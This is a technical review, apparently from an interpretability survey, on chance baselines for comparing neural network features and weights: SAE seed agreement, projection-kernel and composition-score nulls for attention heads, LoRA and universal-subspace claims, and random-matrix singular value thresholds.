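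The peak near 1 consists of features that appear in both dictionaries. The lower peak, around 0.3, could come from chance alone. For the best of 8,192 random candidates in 128 dimensions, the formula gives an average score of 0.33, with nine out of ten scores between 0.29 and 0.37. A cosine of 0.3 would suggest a weak but real match if only one pair had been compared, because it is more than three standard deviations above zero.

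Simulated dictionaries of random directions confirm this, since their scores have almost the same histogram as the trained dictionaries' scores below 0.5. The earth mover's distance between two histograms measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one into the other. The distance between the trained and random histograms was at most about twice the distance between two random ones. The comparison also detected a small change in the null model. Using 16,384 random candidates instead of 8,192 changed the average best cosine by only about 0.01, but the histogram was clearly further from the others.

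A feature in the lower peak scores at chance, whether it is an artefact of training or represents something real that the larger dictionary does not capture.

Larger dictionaries had more features in the upper peak, but a smaller share of their features were there. More than 90% of the features in the 256-feature dictionary had a close match in the largest dictionary, compared with fewer than 25% of those in the 4,096-feature dictionary.

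### Training the same autoencoder twice

If SAEs uncover the features that a model really uses, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same features, whatever random weights they start from. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) tests this with SAEs that differ only in the random seed that sets their starting weights. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) extends the test to 96 seeds. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) compares seven kinds of SAE and argues that agreement between runs should be a standard measure of quality. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) varies the amount of training data and compares each SAE with one trained on 500 million tokens.

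Each SAE feature has an encoder direction, which determines how strongly the feature responds to an activation, and a decoder direction, which the feature adds to the reconstruction. The last column of the table gives the average best cosine for isotropic random dictionaries of the same size.

| Study | Dictionaries | Criterion for a match | Result | Chance level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
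| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, 32,768 features | same partner by encoder and decoder, both cosines at least 0.7 | 42% of features | 0.15 |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, about 131,000 features | same as above | 30% of features | 0.07 |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, 16,384 features | decoder MCS of at least 0.7 in at least 95% of the other runs | 52% of features | 0.14 |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M, 16,384 features | no cut-off; average decoder cosine of matched pairs | 0.80 | 0.15 |
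| Ghosh and colleagues | Gemma-2 2B, 5 to 50 million tokens against 500 million | same partner by encoder and decoder, both cosines at least 0.7 | 2 to 47% of features | 0.08–0.09 |

The cut-off of 0.7 is far above chance in every row. When two directions have a cosine of 0.7, projecting one onto the other keeps about half of its squared length, so the choice of cut-off is a judgement about how much similarity to require. A feature below the cut-off may still resemble its partner much more closely than a random direction would.

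Paulo and Belrose's scores also formed two groups. Features whose encoder and decoder directions led to the same partner had an average cosine of 0.72, and the unmatched features averaged 0.33. A score of 0.33 is the chance level for the small transformer, which has 128 dimensions. In Pythia-160M, which has 768, it is more than twice the chance level, and a best match of 0.33 would have a p-value below one in a quadrillion under the isotropic null model. The low group in this experiment is therefore not a set of random directions, even though it looks much like the low group in the earlier experiment.

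In runs from 96 seeds, Gerasimov and colleagues found that about 10% of features were unstable, meaning that they reappeared in at most 5% of the other runs. These features occupied fewer dimensions than the stable ones. Their effective rank, a measure of how many directions a set of vectors uses, was 59 to 65% of the full dimension, compared with about 80% for stable features. The main directions of one run's unstable features also accounted for the unstable features of another run almost as well as those from the same run. This suggests that unstable features from different runs occupy the same region of the space but point in different directions within it.

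Gerasimov and colleagues showed in a simulation that this can happen. They built artificial data in 32 dimensions from 80 ordinary features and 20 that all lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the ordinary features in almost every run, but a typical feature from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. They caution that this doesn't prove that all instability in real models has the same cause. A smaller region can't explain the average of 0.33 by itself. If the features of both SAEs in Pythia-160M were spread evenly over 60% of the dimensions, the chance level would rise only from 0.15 to 0.19. The rest of the increase to 0.33 must come from a more uneven spread or from real partial overlap.

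The share of matched features depends heavily on the kind of SAE. The 52% in the table is for a TopK SAE, which keeps only the 64 strongest features for each input. SAEs that penalize activity had 76 to 81% stable features and fewer than 1% unstable ones, but they reconstructed the activations less accurately. Longer training helped only up to a point, and about 8% of TopK features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. Raising the cut-off lowers the stable share for every kind of SAE but doesn't change their ranking.

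Song and colleagues present their average of 0.80 as a more hopeful result. They chose the training settings that gave the highest agreement for each kind of SAE, so 0.80 is an attainable level of agreement rather than a typical one. Still, it is much too far above the chance level of 0.15 for this choice to explain the difference. Agreement was higher for common features, with average cosines of 0.96 for the most frequently active ones and 0.51 for the rarest.

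Their data also show that a match can beat chance and still mean little. They had one language model describe what each feature responds to and another rate the similarity of each matched pair's descriptions from 1 to 10. Only about 2% of matched pairs had cosines below 0.19, which is near the top of the chance range. The average rating was 3.3 for pairs between 0.19 and 0.34, 4.1 for those between 0.34 and 0.58, and 8.3 for those above 0.58. Most pairs between 0.19 and 0.58 are thus closer than random directions, but their descriptions have little in common. This supports using a cut-off well above chance when claiming that two runs found the same feature.

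### What one-to-one matching changes

MCS can match several features to the same partner. If one SAE has five near-copies of a feature and another SAE has only one, all five get a high score. Paulo and Belrose, Song et al., and Ghosh et al. instead use the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs features one to one to maximize total similarity. Four of the five copies are then paired with less similar features.

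One-to-one matching also changes the null model, because two random features can no longer share a partner. In large dictionaries, this lowers the average cosine only slightly, by less than 0.01 compared with MCS for tens of thousands of random features in 768 dimensions. The choice of method also makes little difference in trained dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose report essentially the same share of matched features with both methods, and Gerasimov and colleagues found that the two methods' matches overlapped by 98%.

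In small dictionaries, chance levels can be high under either method. Song and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial data with 16 known features in eight dimensions. The TopK SAE recovered these features with an average absolute cosine of 0.97, while a standard SAE reached 0.63. But the best of 16 random directions has an average absolute cosine of 0.68 with any given feature. One-to-one matching lowers this average, though it stays above 0.6 if we treat the cosines as independent. The standard SAE may therefore have done no better than a random dictionary.

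A feature's encoder and decoder directions are often similar, so requiring both to lead to the same partner is weaker evidence than a second, independent check would be. Two unrelated random pairings of 16,384 features would agree on only one feature on average. If the encoder and decoder directions were identical, however, their pairings would agree on every feature, even between unrelated SAEs. The chance level for agreement therefore depends on how closely the two directions align within each SAE.

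Ghosh and colleagues found that after 5 million training tokens, 67% of the features in one type of SAE had the same partner by both directions, but only 2% also passed the cut-off of 0.7. The average decoder cosine was 0.45, about five times the chance level. They stress that agreement on a partner is weaker evidence than a high cosine. For example, in one pair with an average cosine below 0.2, one feature responded to the word "average" and its statistical context, while its partner responded to mathematical formatting.

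Shared starting weights can also produce matches. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe, both features have the same position in their dictionaries. This would be very unlikely if the SAEs had started from independent weights, so they probably started from the same ones. Some of their similarity would then be left over from the start of training. Paulo and Belrose raise the same concern about Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. Its developers at Google DeepMind told them that every SAE in the collection started from the same seed, which may explain why other researchers had found good matches between SAEs for neighbouring layers. A null model of independent random dictionaries can't detect this problem. A better baseline would be the match between SAEs that share their starting weights but were trained on unrelated data.

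## Random subspaces and products of random weight matrices

An attention head reads from one subspace of the residual stream and writes to another, so testing whether two heads interact means comparing subspaces or weight matrices rather than single directions. In GPT-2 small, two random 64-dimensional subspaces still share the equivalent of 5.3 dimensions on average, and the composition score of two randomly oriented matrices is about 0.036. Both numbers follow because the squared cosine between two random directions in d dimensions averages 1/d. Trained weights depart from these baselines so easily that a significant departure is weak evidence about whether two heads interact.

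### Principal angles and the projection kernel

The first principal angle between two m-dimensional subspaces is the smallest angle between a nonzero vector in one and a nonzero vector in the other. The second is the smallest such angle among vectors perpendicular to the first pair, and so on until there are m angles. Two different planes through the origin in three-dimensional space meet in a line, so their first principal angle is 0 and their second is the angle between the planes.

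A matrix's singular values are the factors by which it stretches space along a set of perpendicular directions. If the columns of U and V are perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces, the cosines of the principal angles are the singular values of UᵀV. The projection kernel (PK) adds up their squares:

PK = cos²θ₁ + … + cos²θ_m = ‖UᵀV‖_F²

The Frobenius norm ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, or equivalently of the sum of its squared singular values. PK is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and m for identical ones. If each subspace is spanned by coordinate axes, PK is the number of axes they share.

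A random direction has on average m/d of its squared length inside a fixed m-dimensional subspace. A random m-dimensional subspace has m perpendicular basis vectors, each of which is a random direction, so its expected overlap with the fixed subspace is m × m/d = m²/d. The basis vectors are not independent, but the average of a sum is the sum of the averages even for dependent quantities. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) compares this to choosing m of d boxes at random twice, where on average m²/d boxes are chosen both times.

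They also derive the variance:

Var(PK) = 2m²(d − m)² / (d²(d − 1)(d + 2))

For GPT-2 small, with m = 64 and d = 768, the mean overlap is 5.33 and the standard deviation is about 0.11. A normal curve with this mean and standard deviation closely matched the overlaps of 100,000 simulated pairs. The spread is small because PK averages out the chance variation of 64² = 4,096 squared cosines.

Individual principal angles vary much more. The average squared cosine between two such subspaces is 64/768, or 1/12, which corresponds to an angle of 73 degrees. But the smallest of the 64 angles is the minimum over all pairs of vectors, one from each subspace. In large random subspaces its cosine is close to 2√(α(1 − α)), where α = m/d is at most one half. For GPT-2 small this is 0.55, or an angle of roughly 57 degrees. A researcher who reported only the smallest angle could easily mistake this for partial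 alignment. If each subspace has more than half the dimensions of the full space, the two must share a direction, so the smallest angle is 0 whatever they represent.

### The composition score

An attention head's query and key weights determine which tokens it attends to, and its value and output weights determine what it copies from them. Elhage and colleagues combine these weights into two d × d matrices, the QK matrix W_QᵀW_K and the OV matrix W_OW_V. What an earlier head writes can affect a later head's queries, keys or values, and they call these effects Q-, K- and V-composition. To measure them, they multiply the earlier head's OV matrix A by the matching matrix B of the later head:

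composition score = ‖BA‖_F / (‖B‖_F ‖A‖_F)

Suppose that A writes along perpendicular unit vectors u_j with singular values a_j, and that B reads along perpendicular unit vectors v_i with singular values b_i. The squared score is then

score² = Σ p_i q_j cos²(v_i, u_j), with p_i = b_i² / Σb² and q_j = a_j² / Σa²

The p_i and the q_j each sum to 1, so the squared score is a weighted average of squared cosines. If we rotate one matrix at random relative to the other, each squared cosine has mean 1/d, and so does their weighted average. The root-mean-square composition score is therefore exactly 1/√d, whatever the singular values.

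The spread does depend on the singular values. Let r_A = 1/Σq_j² and r_B = 1/Σp_i². These are the effective dimensions of the two matrices, with squared singular values in place of variances. Adding up the variances and covariances of the squared cosines gives

Var(score²) = 2(d/r_A − 1)(d/r_B − 1) / (d²(d − 1)(d + 2))

When both effective dimensions are much smaller than d, the standard deviation of the squared score is about √(2/(r_A r_B)) times its mean. For a composition score of 0.05 in 768 dimensions, whose square is almost twice the chance average, the consequences are large:

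| Effective dimension of each matrix | Standard deviation of score², relative to its mean | Standard deviations by which 0.05² exceeds the mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 64 (all singular values equal) | 2% | 45 |
| 16 | 9% | 11 |
| 4 | 35% | 2.6 |
| 1 (one singular value dominates) | 141% | 0.7 |

In the last row, the score is the absolute cosine of two directions, and averaging no longer reduces the noise. A single cutoff for all pairs of heads would therefore tend to pick out pairs with a few dominant singular values, even if every head were randomly oriented. Rotating one of the two real matrices at random avoids this problem, because it preserves the singular values and so gives each pair its own null distribution.

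### Subtracting the random average

Elhage and colleagues used the composition score to study a two-layer, attention-only transformer. They subtracted the average score of random matrices of the same shapes from the score for each pairing of a first-layer head with a second-layer head. This makes the average chance score zero, but it doesn't account for differences in spread.

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" reported that most heads composed much less than random matrices would. The only notable composition was K-composition between several second-layer heads and one first-layer head, which attends mainly to the previous token. The second-layer heads were induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. To do this, they need information about which token preceded each position, which the first-layer head supplies.

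Two randomly oriented heads interact slightly, so a score well below the random average suggests that training has reduced the overlap between what one head writes and what the other reads. Zero on this scale means the amount of interaction expected from random orientation, so heads that don't interact at all have a negative score.

However, the diagram behind these observations contained an error. To save time, the team's software reordered the matrices in each product, which preserves the product's trace and eigenvalues but not its Frobenius norm. For example, suppose one matrix copies the second coordinate into the first and discards everything else, while another keeps only the first coordinate. Applying the copying matrix first gives a nonzero result, but applying it second gives zero.

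The faulty K-composition score measured how much an induction head's query draws on the subspace that the earlier head moves information into. An induction head should have this property, so the score highlighted induction and filtered out other kinds of composition. The corrected diagram still shows strong K-composition with the previous-token head, and it also shows that two of the induction heads rely on a different head, which attends to the last several tokens. The remark that most heads fall below the random level accompanied the faulty diagram, and the correction doesn't address it, so it is weak evidence about trained models.

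An easy way to check for errors like this one is to compute the score with independent Gaussian weights, for which the chance level is known. The correct formula gives about 1/√d, and the reordered product gives about √m/d, where m is the width of a head. With the dimensions of GPT-2 small, these values are 0.036 and 0.010.

### Do high scores find heads that work together?

Yamagiwa and colleagues argue that the composition score is a poor guide to how heads are connected because large singular values dominate it. A few strongly weighted directions can produce a high score even if the two subspaces overlap little overall. Standard preprocessing steps also change the score substantially, even though they leave the model's output unchanged. PK depends only on the subspaces, and it equals m² times the squared composition score computed with all nonzero singular values set equal.

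The team first returned to a two-layer attention-only model with two previous-token heads in the first layer and two induction heads in the second. PK was high when either previous-token head was paired with the stronger induction head, and low for all other pairs. The composition score was high for only one of those two pairs and noisier than PK for the others.

The main test used GPT-2 small, in which earlier research had identified heads involved in indirect object identification. In this task, a sentence introduces two people and repeats one of the names, and the model must supply the other. The team used these labels and added the heads that scored highest on tests for previous-token and induction behaviour, giving 36 labelled heads out of 144. They compared each head's output subspace with the query, key and value subspaces of every head in all later layers, which gives 9,504 pairs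 of heads for each kind of comparison. They ranked the pairs by score and checked whether the labelled heads were near the top.

Their measure was the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of the selected heads that have a label, recall is the share of the labelled heads that the selection includes, and the area averages precision over all levels of recall. A random ranking would score roughly the share of heads that have a label. The table gives averages over queries, keys and values, including results for two other models:

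| Model | Share of heads with a label | Projection kernel | Composition score | CKA on weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small | 0.25 | 0.395 | 0.265 | 0.356 |
| BLOOM-560M | 0.11 | 0.268 | 0.141 | 0.155 |
| Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct | 0.12 | 0.251 | 0.190 | 0.092 |

PK has the highest average in all three models. In GPT-2 small, the composition score is barely better than a random ranking, and PK's advantage there comes mostly from queries (0.446 against 0.227) and keys (0.451 against 0.352). For values, PK reaches 0.289, while CKA reaches 0.409.

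A second test was whether heads with the same function have similar weights. The clearest case was the key subspaces of the six induction heads in GPT-2 small. These heads form 15 of the 10,296 head pairs, so a random ranking would score about 0.0015. The composition score reached 0.066 and PK reached 0.685.

Using PK, the team also came across head 7 in layer 4 of GPT-2 small, which had high overlaps with many earlier and later heads. This head attends almost entirely to the current token, so it may relay information from earlier heads to later ones, although the residual stream already carries that information forward.

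These results support using PK to choose which heads to investigate. They are weaker evidence that a high-scoring pair interacts, because the main test measures whether PK finds labelled heads, not whether it finds the right connections between them. PK also misses some known connections. In the indirect object task, two groups of heads that detect repeated tokens feed into the keys of a third group, but their overlaps with those keys are small.

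### Why the random null is easy to reject

The normal distribution with mean 5.33 and standard deviation 0.11 appears to provide a significance test for overlap. Comparing the output subspaces of earlier heads with the query, key and value subspaces of later ones takes 28,512 tests. Even after correcting for that many tests, an overlap of about 5.8 would be significant, although it exceeds chance by only half a dimension out of 64.

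Yamagiwa and colleagues use the distribution as a common reference for all 16 ways of pairing query, key, value and output weights, and measure how far each set of real overlaps departs from it. The departure was large when an earlier head's output weights were paired with a later head's query, key or value weights, which is the direction information flows through the model. It was smallest when an earlier head's value weights were paired with a later head's output weights. Those weights would not be expected to match, because the earlier head applies its value weights before the later head has produced any output.

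Even in this closest case, the spread of the real overlaps differed noticeably from the theoretical spread. The team therefore warns against using the random distribution to test for differences between kinds of pairing, and recommends a baseline built from the observed weights.

The same caution applies to individual pairs of heads. Suppose that training confined all heads to the same 500 of the 768 dimensions but oriented them at random within those 500. The expected overlap would be 64²/500, or 8.2, which is 26 standard deviations above the mean of the null distribution. Nearly every pair would be highly significant, although no head would have a special relation to any other. An overlap is evidence that two particular heads are connected only if it is unusually large compared with the overlaps of similar pairs in the same model, such as the same earlier head paired with other heads in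 the later layer.

### The random baseline in the LoRA paper

To reduce the resources needed for fine-tuning, low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a model's original weights and trains a small adapter, the product of two thin matrices, to add to them. Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced the method in *LoRA* (2021), which contains an early comparison of trained subspaces with random ones. They trained adapters for GPT-3 with ranks of 8 and 64, where the rank is the number of independent directions available to the adapter, and measured how far the leading singular directions of one adapter lay within those of the other. Their score was PK divided by the dimension of the smaller subspace, so a score of 1 means that the larger subspace fully contains the smaller one.

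The top direction of one adapter had a similarity above 0.5 with the top direction of the other, while most other directions overlapped little. The team also compared two rank-64 adapters trained from different random seeds, with a pair of random Gaussian matrices for comparison. The adapters shared several directions, while the random matrices shared essentially none.

The chance level for this score is the dimension of the larger subspace divided by d, or about 0.005 for two 64-dimensional subspaces in GPT-3's 12,288 dimensions. Comparing the score with chance therefore rules out coincidence, but it doesn't show why the adapters agree. They had the same base model and the same task, and either could be the reason.

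### The universal weight subspace claim

This ambiguity is central to the much broader claim in *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* (Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) that networks with the same architecture converge to a shared low-dimensional subspace of weights, largely regardless of task, data or initialization. The paper analyses more than 1,200 models, including 500 LoRA adapters for Mistral-7B, about 500 vision transformers and 50 versions of LLaMA-3-8B.

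For each layer, the researchers stacked the weight matrices from all the models, subtracted a mean and computed the principal components. A few components held most of the variance. In the Mistral adapters, most of the information lay in 16 or fewer directions per layer. The paper plots these results against a reference curve for independent subspaces, which represents the case where each model learns its own directions.

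The real curves fall far more steeply than independence would predict. In an isotropic 4,096-dimensional space, 16 directions would hold only about 0.4% of the variance, or slightly more in a finite sample. The team also rebuilt models from the shared components alone. Five rebuilt vision transformers that were not used to find the subspace had 87.8% accuracy, compared with 91.3% for the originals. When the team rebuilt Mistral adapters from the leftover components, performance dropped sharply. This control shows that the leading components carry the useful information, but it doesn't explain why different models share them.

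The most obvious explanation is common ancestry. Several commenters raised this point in *The universal weight subspace hypothesis* (lukeplato, 2025), a Hacker News discussion of the paper. One objected that the 500 vision transformers were fine-tuned from a single base model, which would make their similarity unsurprising. Another compared the result to human genetics, where a few components also capture most of the variation because people share ancestors. The comments are informal, but the objection is serious, as a simple example shows.

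Suppose that every fine-tuned model is the same base weights plus its own small random change. The leading components of the stacked matrices will be close to those of the base model and will reconstruct a new fine-tuned model well, even though the changes have nothing in common. Subtracting a mean doesn't necessarily remove the base weights. Kaushik and colleagues subtract one average vector per layer rather than the average weight matrix, and they acknowledge that this departs from the idealized setting in which centring cancels the base weights.

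LoRA adapters don't contain the base weights, but they can inherit directions from the base model. The gradient updates to an adapter's input-side matrix are combinations of the activations entering the layer. If those activations are anisotropic, adapters for unrelated tasks will tend to share directions. A more demanding null model than independence is to fine-tune the same base model on random labels and measure how similar the resulting weights are.

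Models trained from scratch are better evidence because they don't start from the same pretrained weights. Kaushik and colleagues rebuilt nine such ResNet-50 image classifiers from a shared subspace, and the classifiers' average accuracy fell only from 81.0% to 77.9%. The team also reports good reconstructions for 20 image generators, each rebuilt from components of the other 19. Both collections are small, and both scored low on the team's own measure of how well a collection suits the analysis.

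One commenter attributed the results for convolutional networks such as ResNet-50 to their architecture, which applies small local filters and so favours certain filter shapes whatever the data. Another pointed out that swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, leaves a network's behaviour unchanged but changes the directions in its weight matrices. We therefore shouldn't expect independently trained networks to use the same directions for the same functions, unless something fixes the order of their units. This makes a shared subspace more surprising if it is real, and the choice of control more important. A good reconstruction is evidence of convergence only if it is better than one from a subspace of the same size taken from unrelated or untrained networks.

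Kaushik and colleagues leave it to future work to separate these factors experimentally. Their evidence supports a shared subspace among models with a common base, which is useful for compressing those models. It doesn't yet establish that networks in general converge to a shared subspace.

### Large weights that do nothing useful

Even a relation that clearly exceeds chance may have no function. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) tested this by measuring what individual connections contribute to a model's predictions. The model had one layer, a 256-dimensional residual stream and 2.9 million parameters. The paper described it in terms of tokens, positions and learned features, and calculated the direct effect of each unit on every other. These effects, about 331 million in total, are called virtual weights and are products of what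 one part of the model writes and what another reads.

The model represents thousands of tokens and features in 256 dimensions, so their directions overlap and produce connections that serve no purpose. An interference weight is a virtual weight that is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. For example, the largest direct weight from the token "IN" to any output raises the probability of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so this weight can only make predictions worse.

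The size of a virtual weight depends only on the model's parameters, but its usefulness also depends on the data. Turner and colleagues measured usefulness by a weight's effectiveness, which is how much it changes the output probabilities, and its helpfulness, which is how much the model's loss (its prediction error) rises on average without it. The weight from "IN" to "utions" was about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from the same token, because other parts of the model outweigh its effect.

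Helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights were helpful and predicted pieces of Chinese characters. For a feature that responds to the ends of French words, the largest weights predicted Arabic script. Effectiveness was a better guide than size to whether a weight was helpful. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, but moderately effective ones included both kinds.

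Removing the least effective 70% of virtual weights raised the loss by 0.01 nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits), and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1 nats. Removing the smallest weights instead raised the loss far more at every level of pruning. A null model for weight geometry can show that a connection is larger than random orientation would produce, but testing whether the model uses that connection requires an experiment like this one on real inputs.

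## Singular values and singular vectors of random weight matrices

The singular values of a single weight matrix also have a chance baseline. If the entries of a 768 × 3,072 matrix are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.02, nearly all its singular values lie between 0.55 and 1.66. Researchers often treat singular values above such a band as learned and those inside it as noise. A value well above the band is good evidence of learning if the band is placed correctly, but researchers have less reason to dismiss the values inside it as noise. For example, layers that were random by construction were indispensable in one experiment.

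### The Marchenko–Pastur law

Each singular value of a matrix is a stretching factor paired with two directions, the right and left singular vectors. The matrix multiplies the part of the input along the right singular vector by the singular value and outputs the result along the left singular vector. For example, the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1) triples the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged, so its singular values are 3 and 1.

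The 768 × 3,072 matrix has the shape of the feed-forward weights in GPT-2 small, and 0.02 is a common standard deviation for initial weights. Each row has 3,072 entries, so its length is about R = 0.02 × √3,072 = 1.11. Each column has 768 entries, and its length is about C = 0.02 × √768 = 0.55. The Marchenko–Pastur law states that the singular values of a large random matrix fill the band from s₋ = R − C to s₊ = R + C, with density

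f(s) = √((s₊² − s²)(s² − s₋²)) / (π C² s)

The band is wide because the largest and smallest singular values are the maximum and minimum length of uᵀW over all unit vectors u in 768 dimensions. These are 1.66 and 0.55. For a u chosen in advance, the length is about 1.11 and varies by only about 0.014 from one random matrix W to the next. In a square matrix R equals C, so the band starts at zero.

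The upper edge is sharp. Under the Tracy–Widom distribution, the largest singular value here has a mean of 1.658 and a standard deviation of about 0.005. This result doesn't require normally distributed entries, but very large entries must be rare. Martin and Mahoney (2018), in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, explain that there is no upper edge if the probability of an entry larger than x falls more slowly than 1/x⁴.

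### How strong a signal must be to stand out

Suppose we add a signal θuvᵀ of strength θ to the random matrix, where u and v are unit vectors chosen independently of the noise. The signal shows up once θ exceeds √(RC), or 0.78, which is well below the 1.66 one might expect. Baik, Ben Arous and Péché discovered this kind of threshold in a closely related problem, in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011) proved the version for rectangular matrices in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, and also worked out how the signal affects the singular vectors.

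Below the threshold, the largest singular value stays at the edge of the band, and its singular vectors are nearly unrelated to u and v. Above it, in the limit of large matrices,

observed singular value = √((θ² + R²)(θ² + C²)) / θ

cos² between u and the left singular vector = (θ⁴ − R²C²) / (θ²(θ² + C²))

cos² between v and the right singular vector = (θ⁴ − R²C²) / (θ²(θ² + R²))

Both squared cosines are zero at the threshold, θ = √(RC). For θ = 1, the numerator is 1 − 1.229 × 0.307 = 0.623. Dividing by 1 + 0.307 gives a squared cosine with u of 0.476, so the cosine is 0.69.

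| Signal strength | Largest singular value | Cosine with u (768 dimensions) | Cosine with v (3,072 dimensions) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.66 | near 0 | near 0 |
| 1.0 | 1.71 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| 2.0 | 2.37 | 0.95 | 0.86 |

The formulas are accurate for matrices of modest size. Nishikawa, Shimizu and Hashiguchi (2025), in *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices*, planted two signals in 100 × 200 random matrices. For the stronger signal, the squared cosine averaged 0.940, compared with the 0.939 the formula predicts.

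The spectrum can reveal weak signals, since a signal at the threshold contributes only about 0.07% of the sum of the matrix's squared entries. But the resulting singular value is larger than the signal's strength, with a signal of strength 1 producing a singular value of 1.71. The filtering method in *Boundary between noise and information applied to filtering neural network weight matrices* (2022) therefore shrinks the large singular values as well as removing the small ones.

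Training violates the assumption that the signal and noise are independent, because the gradients depend on the initial weights. Outliers still appear in simplified models of training. *Decomposing SGD Dynamics in Neural Networks* (2026) simulated a network learning a known target and found a largest squared singular value of 63.3, whereas the initial band ended at 4. In the solvable model of *Random Matrix Theory of Early-Stopped Gradient Flow* (2026), the signal may leave the band permanently, never leave it, or leave it and later return as the network fits noise in the data.

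### Outliers and heavy tails in trained networks

Martin and Mahoney compared the squared singular values of trained networks with the band expected for random weights. LeNet5, a small digit classifier from the 1990s that they retrained, fitted the band well. In a layer of 2,450 × 500 weights, most squared singular values lay in a band that ended at about 3.5, and a few outliers reached as far as 25. The squared singular values of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had no visible upper edge and trailed off roughly as a power law, with exponents of 2.29, 2.25 and 3.02 in three layers. Across about a hundred layers of other image and language models, more than 80% of the fitted exponents were between 2 and 4. Martin and Mahoney concluded that in large modern networks no particular singular value size separates signal from noise.

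Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, used tests that don't depend on where the band lies. Neighbouring singular values of a random matrix are rarely very close together, and the gaps between them follow a known distribution. The gaps in all 22 layers they tested from trained image classifiers fitted this distribution, with a lowest p-value of 0.16. They also tested the singular vectors, whose entries should be normally distributed if the matrix is random. In a 512 × 512 layer, only the vectors with the largest singular values clearly failed this test.

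Adding random noise to almost any fixed matrix produces the same distribution of gaps, so passing the test on gaps shows that a matrix contains randomness but does not rule out a non-random component.

Thamm and colleagues also tested the power laws and rejected them in six of eight cases. This is consistent with the finding that trained matrices have outliers. A power law can fit better than the alternatives and still fit badly, in which case its exponent only roughly describes the tail. The result also depends on which alternatives are compared. *Early-stopping for Transformer model training* (2025) identified significantly heavy-tailed matrices in transformers by comparing the power law with an exponential, which is a weak alternative.

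How far a matrix departs from the band depends on how the network was trained. When Martin and Mahoney reduced the batch size, the number of examples per training step, from 500 to 2, the spectrum of a small version of AlexNet went from nearly random to heavy-tailed. *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (2025) reports a similar progression. Outliers appeared while the rest of the spectrum still resembled the band, and at smaller batch sizes the rest became heavy-tailed. In that experiment the learning rate rose as the batch size fell, so either change could be responsible.

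### Small singular values in language models

In language models, the pattern of outliers depends on the matrix's role. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, analysed BERT, Pythia-410M and Llama 3.1 8B. Query matrices had large outliers in all three models, while the singular values of attention-output matrices stayed closer to the band. In BERT and Pythia, up-projections, which expand the residual stream into the wider feed-forward layer, had outliers both above and below the band.

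To check whether the outliers came from learning, the team compared each right singular vector with every principal component of the activations entering the layer and kept the highest cosine. In one BERT up-projection, this maximum reached more than 0.5 for outliers at both ends of the spectrum. The highest cosine with 768 random directions would average about 0.12, so the match is far above chance even after accounting for the number of comparisons. Vectors inside the band scored much lower.

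This overlap shows where training changed the matrix, since weight updates are combinations of the incoming activations. It doesn't show that the model's predictions depend on the change. To test this, the team removed a tenth of the singular values at a time from all of Pythia's matrices of one type. Removing the largest tenth damaged the predictions most. In the up- and down-projections, removing the smallest tenth did more damage than removing a tenth from the middle, although it changes the matrix least.

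Staats and colleagues point out that in a non-square matrix every singular value starts well above zero. Training can then store information by lowering one, which weakens the network's response to its input direction relative to others. A small singular value can also have a large effect if the activations along its input direction are very large.

The team argues that small singular values matter mainly after fine-tuning. When they removed the smallest tenth of the singular values from BERT and then fine-tuned it to answer yes-or-no questions, accuracy hardly changed. When they fine-tuned first and removed the values afterward, accuracy fell sharply. However, only the first model was trained after the removal, and that training may have repaired the damage. The experiment doesn't distinguish this explanation from the claim that fine-tuning stores information in small singular values.

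Averages over a whole spectrum can miss effects at its extremes. *Transforming Rank* (2026) measured how closely the singular vectors of GPT-2 Medium's up-projections line up with those of its down-projections, on a scale where 1 is the random level. The average was 0.96, but the twenty directions at one extreme scored about 5, and the twenty at the other scored about 3.

### The noise level is a choice

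The band's position depends on the standard deviation of the noise. This standard deviation is not directly observable in a trained matrix, and its initial value may no longer apply. In the model of *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics* (2026), the band narrows during training as the noise variance changes.

Researchers have estimated the noise level in several ways. Martin and Mahoney adjusted it until the band looked right. Thamm and colleagues set the lower edge at the smallest observed singular value and fitted the upper edge and the variance separately, so their curve has more free parameters than the law. *Diffract* (2026) takes the noise level from a randomised copy of the matrix. Staats and colleagues used the variance of each trained matrix's entries, because regularisation had shrunk some of Llama's weights.

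Estimating the noise from the variance of a matrix's entries overstates it, because that variance includes the signal. Suppose our 768 × 3,072 matrix also contains 50 signals of strength 3. The standard deviation of its entries rises from 0.02 to about 0.024, and the fitted band moves from 0.55–1.66 to 0.67–2.02. Another signal of strength 1.5 would produce a singular value of 1.99, inside the fitted band, even though its left singular vector has a cosine of 0.90 with the true direction. About 8% of the ordinary noise values would also fall below the band and look like small outliers. Some of the small outliers in language models could be artefacts of this, though that wouldn't explain their overlap with the activations or the damage from removing them.

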